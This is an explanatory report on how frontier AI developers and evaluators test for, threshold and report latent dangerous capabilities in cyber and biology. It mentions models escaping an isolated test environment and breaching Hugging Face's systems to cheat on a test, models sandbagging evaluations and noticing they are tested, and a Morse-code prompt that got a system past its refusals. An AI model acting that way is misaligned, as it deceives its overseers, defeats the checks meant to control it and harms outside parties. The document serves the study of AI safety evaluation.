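# Monitoring AI models for dangerous capabilities that have not yet shown in use

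## What is a latent dangerous capability, and why monitor for it?

Monitoring for dangerous capabilities means trying to find out what an AI model could help someone do, such as break into a power company's computers or make a biological weapon, before anyone has used it that way. It mainly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The companies that build these models do most of the testing, government institutes and outside researchers do some of it, and several governments have begun to write rules on what companies must disclose. Their work is difficult because nobody has a full list of what a model can do when its developer releases it.

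### How a model acquires abilities its makers did not choose

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers make a model. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a large network of adjustable numbers (the model's parameters, or "weights"). The training procedure keeps changing those numbers so that the network improves at a simple task, such as predicting the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples or rewards it for good answers (reinforcement learning). Engineers then build the model into a system with filters, memory, web access and other tools.

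Testing goes on alongside this work. A developer's staff often use a model before its public release, or without ever releasing it. This is called internal use. Release usually means giving the public access through an app or a paid connection to the developer's computers. Some developers publish a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter.

AI models learn their abilities in training, and these abilities are spread across billions or trillions of parameters in a form that researchers cannot yet read reliably. *Unexpected capabilities*, an explainer from the European think tank CFG, describes models as "grown, not built". Developers find out what a model can do much as its users do, by trying it. Training in one field can also produce skills in another. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos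 Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model's skill at attacking software came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, and it was a main reason Anthropic restricted the release in April 2026, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

A single success in testing proves that a model has a capability, but repeated failures show only that it failed under the conditions tested. CFG gives the example of a model that lies once in a hundred tests, which shows that it can lie. A model that never lies in those tests may still be able to. Gaps in testing therefore leave uncertainty, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, but that uncertainty does not prove that the model has a hidden dangerous capability.

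### Capability, propensity and harm

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would materially help a person, or the model itself, cause severe harm. "Materially" excludes, for example, a clear summary of a virology textbook, which adds little for someone who already has the textbook. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a skill as dangerous when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Researchers measure this help as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it.

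A model's capability, or what it can do, differs from its propensity, or what it tends to do. *VirtualCrime* (2026) tested models in simulated crimes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally able, carrying out 85.2% and 84.2% of their turns without failure, but their rates of "over-harm" were 18.3% and 5.0%. Measuring ability alone would not have revealed this difference.

A model can be dangerous while doing exactly what its user intends, if that user is a criminal, and it may be harmless even when it breaks rules in trying to be useful. Dangerous capability and rule-breaking can also occur together. CSIS describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to obtain information that helped them cheat on the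 test.

Realised harm is a third category, and it may never occur. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models without waiting for an attack, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, filters and account checks, that stop users from drawing on a capability the model has.

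A latent capability is one that a model has, or that someone could elicit with modest effort, but that nobody has yet seen in use. The main reason to look for such capabilities early is that a test can offer some evidence before the harm occurs. This helps with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": governments that act on thin evidence may lock in useless rules, and governments that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed. Early testing matters even more for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have already copied.

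### Why a capability can stay unseen

A dangerous capability can go unnoticed because nobody has tested for it. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, cites a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when a user asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after release. Reading Morse code is harmless in itself, but the developer had missed that users could use it to bypass the system's refusals.

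A test may also understate what a model can do. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The number of attempts alone can change the result. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.01$, a single try fails 99% of the time, but 256 tries produce at least one success about 92% of the time. An attacker who can easily check whether a piece of attack code works can make that many tries, while someone growing a virus can't. Models can also perform worse in tests than in other settings, a pattern called sandbagging that researchers have observed in experiments.

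Safeguards hide other capabilities from ordinary users. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, separate AI systems screen each request and pass those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model. When Anthropic set the screening to block cybersecurity requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber tests. A member of the public could easily conclude that the model lacks a skill that a vetted security team uses daily. Anthropic kept the same division for its 5.1 models in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

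Finally, a capability may appear only with new tools, more computing power or further training. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into. A month after the launch of Mythos Preview, the institute tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model. This checkpoint was the first model to complete a range called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

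### Does later training reveal an ability or create it?

The Cooling Tower result does not show whether the earlier version already had the skill in a weak form. Researchers disagree about the general question, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reward the correct ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each many tries at every problem. The trained models did better on a single try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the original "base" models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9% at 128 tries. Lucky guesses could explain this, so the researchers read the reasoning behind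 correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in a set of school mathematics. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems. The training seems to have made good answers more frequent without adding new ones.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show why one might expect this. When training rewards good answers but holds the model close to its starting point, the ideal result is

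$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_0(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q$ is the probability after training. $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training of this kind multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero. An answer that starts out a thousand times less likely than another becomes the more likely of the two once its advantage in reward, divided by $\beta$, exceeds $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. From outside, that can look like a skill appearing suddenly.

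Real language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so zero probability is of little practical use as a test of what a model cannot do. Li and Liu therefore use the term "accessible support" for the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice with a finite amount of sampling, search and training. Post-training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and as creation if it enlarges the set.

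Training can enlarge the range of problems a model can solve, without much work. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares a group of the model's own attempts and reinforces the better ones, so it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for problems that a model solved only after many tries, or not at all in 256. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to twenty of these problems, then went back to reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, the share of problems solved within 256 tries was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that share by half a point.

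The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Training on reward alone seems mostly to make a model more reliable at what it can already do, while new information extends what it can do. Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model's answers adds new patterns of reasoning. Still, the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the general question as open. Both experiments used small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so we can only guess how far the results apply to frontier models. The same is true of fields like laboratory biology, where a computer can't grade the answers.

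Whether later training reveals abilities or creates them affects how long a test result stays valid. If training mostly reveals them, a thorough enough test of today's model can find what someone will draw out of it next year. If training creates them, a reassuring result may no longer hold after the next round. People who monitor models do not need to settle this question first, because a capability that a model could show with twenty worked examples and some training is a practical concern either way. This is why the definition of "latent" includes what a model could show with modest effort. What counts as modest effort is a judgement that depends on who is trying, and with an open-weight model anyone could try.

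### Thresholds and gates

Developers cannot treat every skill as a hazard, so they set capability thresholds, which are levels of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government must take stated precautions. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes these as if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place or delay release or development. Google, for example, set an early threshold at a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025.

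CSIS pictures an actor climbing a ladder to a gate, the point beyond which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. The ladder's rungs are expertise, money, materials, equipment and access. Every actor starts with some of them, though a state laboratory has most and a novice has very few. A model adds rungs, so the same model can bring a trained virologist to the gate and leave an amateur far below. The gate's height represents how hard it is to reach, not how bad the harm beyond it would be.

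In biology, people can get written instructions from an AI model and still lack the laboratory skill to carry them out. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to completing the multi-stage work.

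A capability threshold is meant to define, in terms of the model alone, when a model would put a worrying actor within reach of causing serious harm. This is hard to define precisely. Karnofsky observed that the companies had published their first thresholds without explaining how they chose them, and words like "significantly" leave testers much room for interpretation. For each threshold, Karnofsky proposes describing the hardest test that is practical to run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. If a model passes, the developer should assume that it may well have crossed the threshold.

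### The four tasks of a monitoring regime

A regime built on thresholds has to detect, report, restrict and keep monitoring. Detection depends on elicitation and on the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the share of real cases they detect. Reporting takes two forms. A capability report covers something dangerous that a model can do, whether or not harm has occurred, while an incident report covers an event that caused harm or nearly did. If a regime collects only incident reports, a latent capability will go unreported until it causes harm or nearly does.

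A developer can restrict a capability by adding safeguards or by offering trusted access, which means releasing the model or the capability only to users it has identified and vetted. Monitoring has to continue after that, because tests miss things. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it widened internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, during monitored internal use. Counts of such events mean little unless they are divided by exposure, the amount of use or contact in which harm could occur, because ten incidents in a thousand sessions call for a different response than ten in a billion.

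People compare these tasks with disease surveillance, which is the continuous collection and analysis of data in order to act on disease. They do so because health authorities also have to find hazards that give no outward sign, such as carriers who can pass on an infection without having symptoms. Health authorities must also use imperfect tests to decide how far to restrict someone who has not yet harmed anybody.

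## How well does testing find a dangerous capability before anyone has used it?

Developers look for dangerous capabilities by running evaluations, which are planned sets of tests, on a model or on people working with it. Evaluations are much better at showing that a model has a skill than at showing that it lacks one. Decisions about the most serious biological threats still depend largely on the opinions of a few experts.

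### The steps of an evaluation

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the public report that accompanies the model's release, describes how Anthropic tested the model for chemical and biological risks. The testing starts from two threat models, which are accounts of who might cause harm, by what route, and what they would need from the AI. CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known kind of weapon. CB-2 concerns a well-funded team that wants to develop a new kind. A model reaches the CB-2 threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit.

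Testers cannot ask anyone to build a weapon, so they choose safer tasks that stand in for parts of the work. They may set exam questions, ask for the design of a harmless molecule, or have people plan a project with the model's help. Anthropic favours long, multi-stage tasks over single questions, because a weapons programme can fail at many points and help at one of them may not change the outcome.

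Testers then have to elicit the capability, which means getting the model to show what it can do. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a weapons test even if it is able to pass, so Anthropic ran much of this testing on a "helpful-only" version, an earlier snapshot without the safeguards against harmful answers. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. Testers also have to decide how much time and computing power to give a model. In a task on designing RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic instructions, each model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In a second round, Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and added eight graded reports of an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so the first round alone would have understated what it could do.

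A score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. For the RNA task, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had results from 57 people at the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. For each automated test, Anthropic also names a level it considers notable.

| Automated test | Level that Anthropic considers notable | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
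| Virology Capabilities Test (questions with images) | Experts' average score, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' safety screening | All five criteria for all ten pathogens, with at least one method | All five criteria for one pathogen |
| Designing RNA and predicting its function | Better than three-quarters of the human participants | Above that level in both parts |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a simple use of a specialised protein model | Better |

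The last step is to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, which requires more than any single score. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may have CB-1 capabilities and applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. The model also passed the notable level on the two CB-2 tests at the end of the table, but Anthropic regards this as necessary but not sufficient for crossing CB-2. It decided that the model had not crossed that threshold, mainly because expert reviewers found that it offered few original ideas, made overoptimistic plans and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

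### What question tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology and includes images like those a researcher might have to interpret. Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times the experts' average. This is good evidence that a model holds knowledge that takes people years of training to acquire, but poor evidence about whether someone without that training could use it. In Anthropic's own exercises, reviewers found that the same model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and gave dose figures that were guesses. An expert who knows how to challenge such an answer will often catch the mistake, while a novice is likely to carry it into the next step.

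Question tests also become less useful once every new model scores far above the experts, because a higher score is then little evidence of greater danger, and small differences may come from the test software. Anthropic updated its version of the virology test in 2026. Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the new version, but on the old version Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not treat these gaps as real differences in ability.

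Automated grading is also less reliable when nobody can check the answers in a laboratory. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA screening test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically. The test's grading can reject an approach that might succeed and pass one that would produce no working virus. A low score is therefore only mildly reassuring, and a high score would be hard to interpret.

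### Agent tasks in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity testers can get closer to the real activity. They give a model some software or a simulated network to attack, then check automatically whether it got in. A success is direct proof of the skill, at least under those conditions. The simplest tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the puzzles that Anthropic used from the Cybench collection. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity chapter in that model's system card, describes nearly all existing cybersecurity benchmarks as saturated, meaning that the model scores too close to the maximum for them to measure further improvement.

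Cyber ranges are harder, and they are expensive enough that testers often make only a few attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the Cooling Tower range, which at the usual 95% confidence level is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. If it had failed all ten times, its true rate could still have been as high as 26%, and a much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. A range can also make a model look too strong if there are no security staff to notice it and shut it out.

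Tests of general software skill have also failed to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities without more hard tasks, which take time to build. METR therefore relied on other evidence, including the trend across earlier models and some information from Anthropic, to conclude that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming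 harder to measure as they grow.

### Trials with people

Uplift trials are the most direct way to measure a dangerous capability. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give both groups the same tasks, and compare the results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial of this kind in which novices did all their work on a computer. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about three and a half times. On one coding task the average score was 0.778 with a model and 0.167 without. The exception was a set of long virology tasks, where people with models scored 0.534 and those with only the internet scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be chance.

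*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the laboratory trial with 153 participants that CSIS cites. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. The tasks together represented the work of producing a virus from genetic material. The two groups began with similar biology experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. In the group with models, 5.2% of participants completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

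That difference is negligible, but the trial could have missed a real effect. The percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. If models had doubled the completion rate, the numbers would have been about ten and five, and in groups this small, even that gap could easily be due to chance. People with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but a modest one remains quite possible.

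It says much less about the models of December 2026, which are several generations newer. A laboratory trial takes months to run and months more to analyse, so its results will always describe models that developers have already replaced. No one has found a test that is both quick and realistic. Question tests take hours and can cover every new model, but they do not involve anyone doing laboratory work.

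A common explanation for results like these is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through hands-on practice and cannot easily put into words. If making a biological weapon depends on such skill, a model that can only supply words will not help a novice much. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) of the research organisation RAND argue that safety assessments have assumed the need for tacit knowledge without showing it. They cite people who carried out difficult technical work without formal training, such as the Norwegian terrorist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. They also point out that scientists have already written down much of the relevant laboratory practice.

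These cases show that the barrier can be overcome, but they don't show how often it holds, because people who tried and failed rarely become known. The laboratory trial partly supports RAND's argument, because a few novices finished the tasks, including some who had no AI model, although most did not. For a threat that a single determined person could carry out, the few who succeed may matter more than the average, and an ordinary comparison of averages is a poor way to detect them.

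Trials with novices also have little bearing on CB-2, which concerns how much a model adds to an already skilled team. To assess this, Anthropic asks specialists to develop scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

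In a separate exercise, five teams, each made up of biologists and people skilled in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise. With only five teams, this is weak evidence, but it points towards the kind of substitution that CB-2 describes.

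*Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique by outside researchers on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2, but objects that so much depended on so few experts, possibly fewer than ten in all. The reviewers also think Anthropic may not have done enough to draw out the model's abilities in the RNA task. They estimate that the human participants used two to ten times the resources the model got, counting two to three hours of work at a well-paid scientist's rate against tokens at about $50 per million.

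### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the model as an improvement in areas such as coding and reasoning. The company judged that it also remained below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the main results. Participants worked with the model for 16 hours on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or about rare-earth elements. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said that they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was 8.4.

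Anthropic gave more weight to other findings. No report had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of phage experts wrote the best one, which suggests that expertise still mattered a good deal. The model was very capable at searching the literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. It therefore lacked the judgement that someone would need from it to replace a leading specialist.

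The verdict is reasonable on this evidence, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The 15 days are an estimate of what would have happened without the model, which a comparison group working without it would have measured directly. Some teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so they might have got more from the model with better software.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 but wants Anthropic to explain what higher number would have changed its conclusion. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and each time the assessors find that the familiar weaknesses remain. If someone then discovers how to overcome those weaknesses, the model could suddenly become far more useful, with no sign of this in the earlier scores.

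The feasibility scale at least has room above current scores to show a jump in capability. If the next model's reports scored 8 out of 10, Anthropic would notice. A jump is harder to catch when it comes after the tests, because users have found a better way of working with a model that its developer has already released.

### How much a clean result is worth

Doctors face the same problem when a screening test comes back negative, and their arithmetic applies here. The calculation uses three numbers: the chance before testing that the model has the capability; the test's sensitivity; and its specificity, the share of models without the capability that the test correctly clears. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance before testing is 20%, the sensitivity is 70% and the specificity is 95%.

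Imagine 1,000 models of this kind. The capability is present in 200 of them, and the test detects it in 140 and misses it in 60. Of the 800 models without it, the test clears 760 and raises a false alarm for 40. Altogether 820 models get a clean result, and 60 of those have the capability:

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{0.20\times 0.30}{0.20\times 0.30+0.80\times 0.95}=\frac{0.06}{0.82}\approx 7.3\%$$

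The clean result has cut the risk from 20% to about 7%. Whether that is low enough depends on how bad the harm would be and on the risk estimated before testing, which should rise as models improve. If that estimate were 50%, the same clean result would leave a 24% risk.

No one knows the sensitivity of real evaluations. To measure it, testers would need a set of models already known to have the capability, and would have to count how many their test caught. Medical researchers can follow patients until the disease appears, but AI developers are trying to act before anyone uses the capability, so they mostly have to argue from the quality of the tasks and the effort they put into elicitation.

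Further tests add little if they miss the same cases as the first. If a second test has the same accuracy and its errors are independent of the first, two clean results bring the risk down to 2.4%, and a third brings it below 1%. However, the errors of AI tests are seldom independent. Suppose that in a quarter of the cases where the capability is present, the testers have failed to elicit it at all, perhaps because the model still refuses some requests or lacks a tool it needs. No test will find it in those cases, and each test finds it about 93% of the time in the rest. Each test alone still has a sensitivity of 70%, as before, but two clean results now leave a risk of 6.6%, and a third leaves it close to 7%.

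The tests of Mythos 5.1 may have shared a weakness of this kind. Anthropic used the helpful-only snapshot for the expert exercises and for several scores on the automated CB-1 tests, and it suspects that some of the weaknesses its experts reported were more pronounced in that snapshot than in the finished model. It saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, so it kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence. In such a situation, eliciting the model's abilities in a different way, or having a different team start afresh, is more useful than adding another set of questions.

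Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and this can affect their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this effect in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. However, those audits examined the models' conduct, not their abilities.

### Why warnings come late

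The screening calculation treats a capability as present or absent at one moment, but abilities grow from model to model, and a developer wants to know when they pass a threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this mathematically. It places all dangers on a single scale of severity, $y$. The true level that AI has reached at time $t$, $y_t$, cannot be observed. Testers have tests for different levels, and their estimate, $\hat y$, is the highest level at which any test was positive.

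The quality of the tests enters through a function $r(y)$, the test sensitivity rate. It is high at levels for which testers have many good tests and zero where they have none. Bova and colleagues assume that a test for a level above the true one always comes back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The probability that it is no higher than some level $\hat y$ is

$$F(\hat y)=\exp\left(-\int_{\hat y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

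The estimate stays that low only if every test between $\hat y$ and the true level misses. The integral adds up the testing effort over that range, and more effort makes it less likely that every test misses.

Two kinds of failure follow. The estimate will on average fall short of the truth, by an amount that depends on how good the tests are near the current frontier. The alarm for any threshold $y^*$ will also tend to come late, because the probability that it has gone off is

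$$P(\hat y\ge y^*)=1-\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

and this is zero at the moment when the true level reaches the threshold.

As an invented example, let the threshold be level 5 and let $r$ be 2 everywhere. The estimate then falls short by about half a level on average. The alarm has a 50% chance of having gone off by the time the true level reaches 5.35, and a 95% chance by 6.5. If AI advances one level a year, those points come about four months and eighteen months after it crosses the threshold. If testers have no tests between levels 5 and 7, the alarm cannot go off until AI has passed level 7, however good the tests below level 5 are. Saturated benchmarks create this kind of gap because they leave testers with many tests for levels that models passed long ago and few for the levels they are reaching now.

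A developer can allow for the delay by setting its alarm below the level it fears. With the same numbers, an alarm at level 3.5 would have a 95% chance of going off by the time AI reached level 5. The drawback is that precautions start while the model may still be well short of the danger. Anthropic did roughly this when it decided to treat models as having CB-1 capabilities before it is sure, and to extend the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 even though it judged the model to be below CB-2.

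Bova and colleagues name two main causes of these failures: uncertainty about how capabilities will develop, and competition between developers, which can leave testing short of resources or keep people from acting on the results. They recommend dividing spending between tests near the current frontier, which keep the estimate up to date, and tests for much more severe dangers, which limit how late an alarm can be if progress suddenly speeds up. This bears on Mowshowitz's worry about a step change. If one model is at level 4 and the next at level 7, the developer will notice only if somebody built tests for level 7 or the levels in between before they seemed necessary. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, Anthropic added no new automated test for CB-2 between late May 2026 and the release of Mythos 5.1 in September.

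The model uses a single scale, so it cannot represent an AI system that is excellent at planning but poor at judging its own ideas, which is how experts described Mythos 5.2. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests will usually be hard to measure accurately. The model is more useful for showing where a testing programme has gaps than for predicting how many months late a warning will be.

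### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators ought to be the best way to correct shared weaknesses, since they bring their own methods and have less reason to hope for a particular answer. Some governments also test models before release. How much any of these testers can add depends on what the developer lets them see.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time. With "black-box" access, evaluators can send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. "White-box" access lets evaluators fully examine the model's internal workings and train it further.

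Each restriction weakens the results. Evaluators who can use only the public version may mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability, and limits on the number of requests may leave them with too few attempts for a firm conclusion. If they cannot train the model further, they cannot find out what a determined user could get a stolen or openly published copy to do. Without information about the developer's own tests, they cannot tell whether the company tested a specially trained version or what it overlooked. Evaluators who have only a few days must use tests they already have, with little time to design new ones, fix faulty ones or rerun them. These restrictions raise the risk of false negatives, capabilities that are present but go undetected. Charnock and colleagues note that the restrictions can also cause false positives when evaluators have no time to check an alarming result.

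The time evaluators get with a model varies. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026 and could read the model's reasoning. METR still based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and used its own tests as a supplement. It is useful to have a second group interpret the evidence, but any mistakes in the company's data will carry over into the assessment.

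The terms of the work set further limits. Under an unpaid agreement, METR examined only whether models could speed up AI research. For Opus 5.5, METR said it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any of Anthropic's own thresholds. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. METR had made those observations on an early snapshot of the model on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release.

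In October, METR completed a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, with access to much more of the company's internal information. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated AI was making that research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. One of the conditions in Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a sustained doubling of the pace. METR could hardly have made this estimate by sending requests to a model for ten days, because the evidence was in how Anthropic's staff were working.

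Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model to help with a crime, details of a model's design are valuable to competitors, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. They suggest matching access to the stakes, with black-box access for a minor update and white-box access when a model's abilities have increased sharply or the decision to release it depends on the result.

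Outside checks have been less thorough in biology than in AI research. *Review of the CB risk determination* found that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological capabilities, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks. The reviewers propose that an outside assessor read all the unpublished data behind the decision, ask the company follow-up questions and publish a conclusion, much as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio has done for one of Anthropic's broader risk reports. This would not require access to the model. The assessor could not find a capability that Anthropic had failed to elicit, but could judge whether three chemists and a handful of biologists were enough to support the decision.

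## What must developers report, to whom and when?

When a developer's tests show that a model can break into a water plant's software, the people who wrote that software and the people who run the plant need to know. Whether anyone must tell them depends on what triggers the legal duty to report. A law can require a capability report once a developer learns what its model can do, or an incident report once something has gone wrong. Most of the law in force in December 2026 requires incident reports. Developers must also disclose some test results, but usually not until they release the model.

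### The American duty of 2023

The United States came closer to capability reporting in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", which it described as able to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. Its three examples, quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), were making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

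Nobody can measure a model's dangerous capabilities before it exists, so the order based its reporting threshold on the computation used in training. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it had harmed anyone, and hand over the results of their safety tests. That much training would take about three months on 30,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second.

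The reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. According to Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, the bureau lacked the mandate and resources to coordinate a response, and it shared little of the information with the rest of the government. They also warned that a new administration might overturn the requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced the requirement. However, the law firm McDermott, in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, traces the threshold in Illinois's new law to the order, and California and New York use the same figure.

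### Coordinated disclosure

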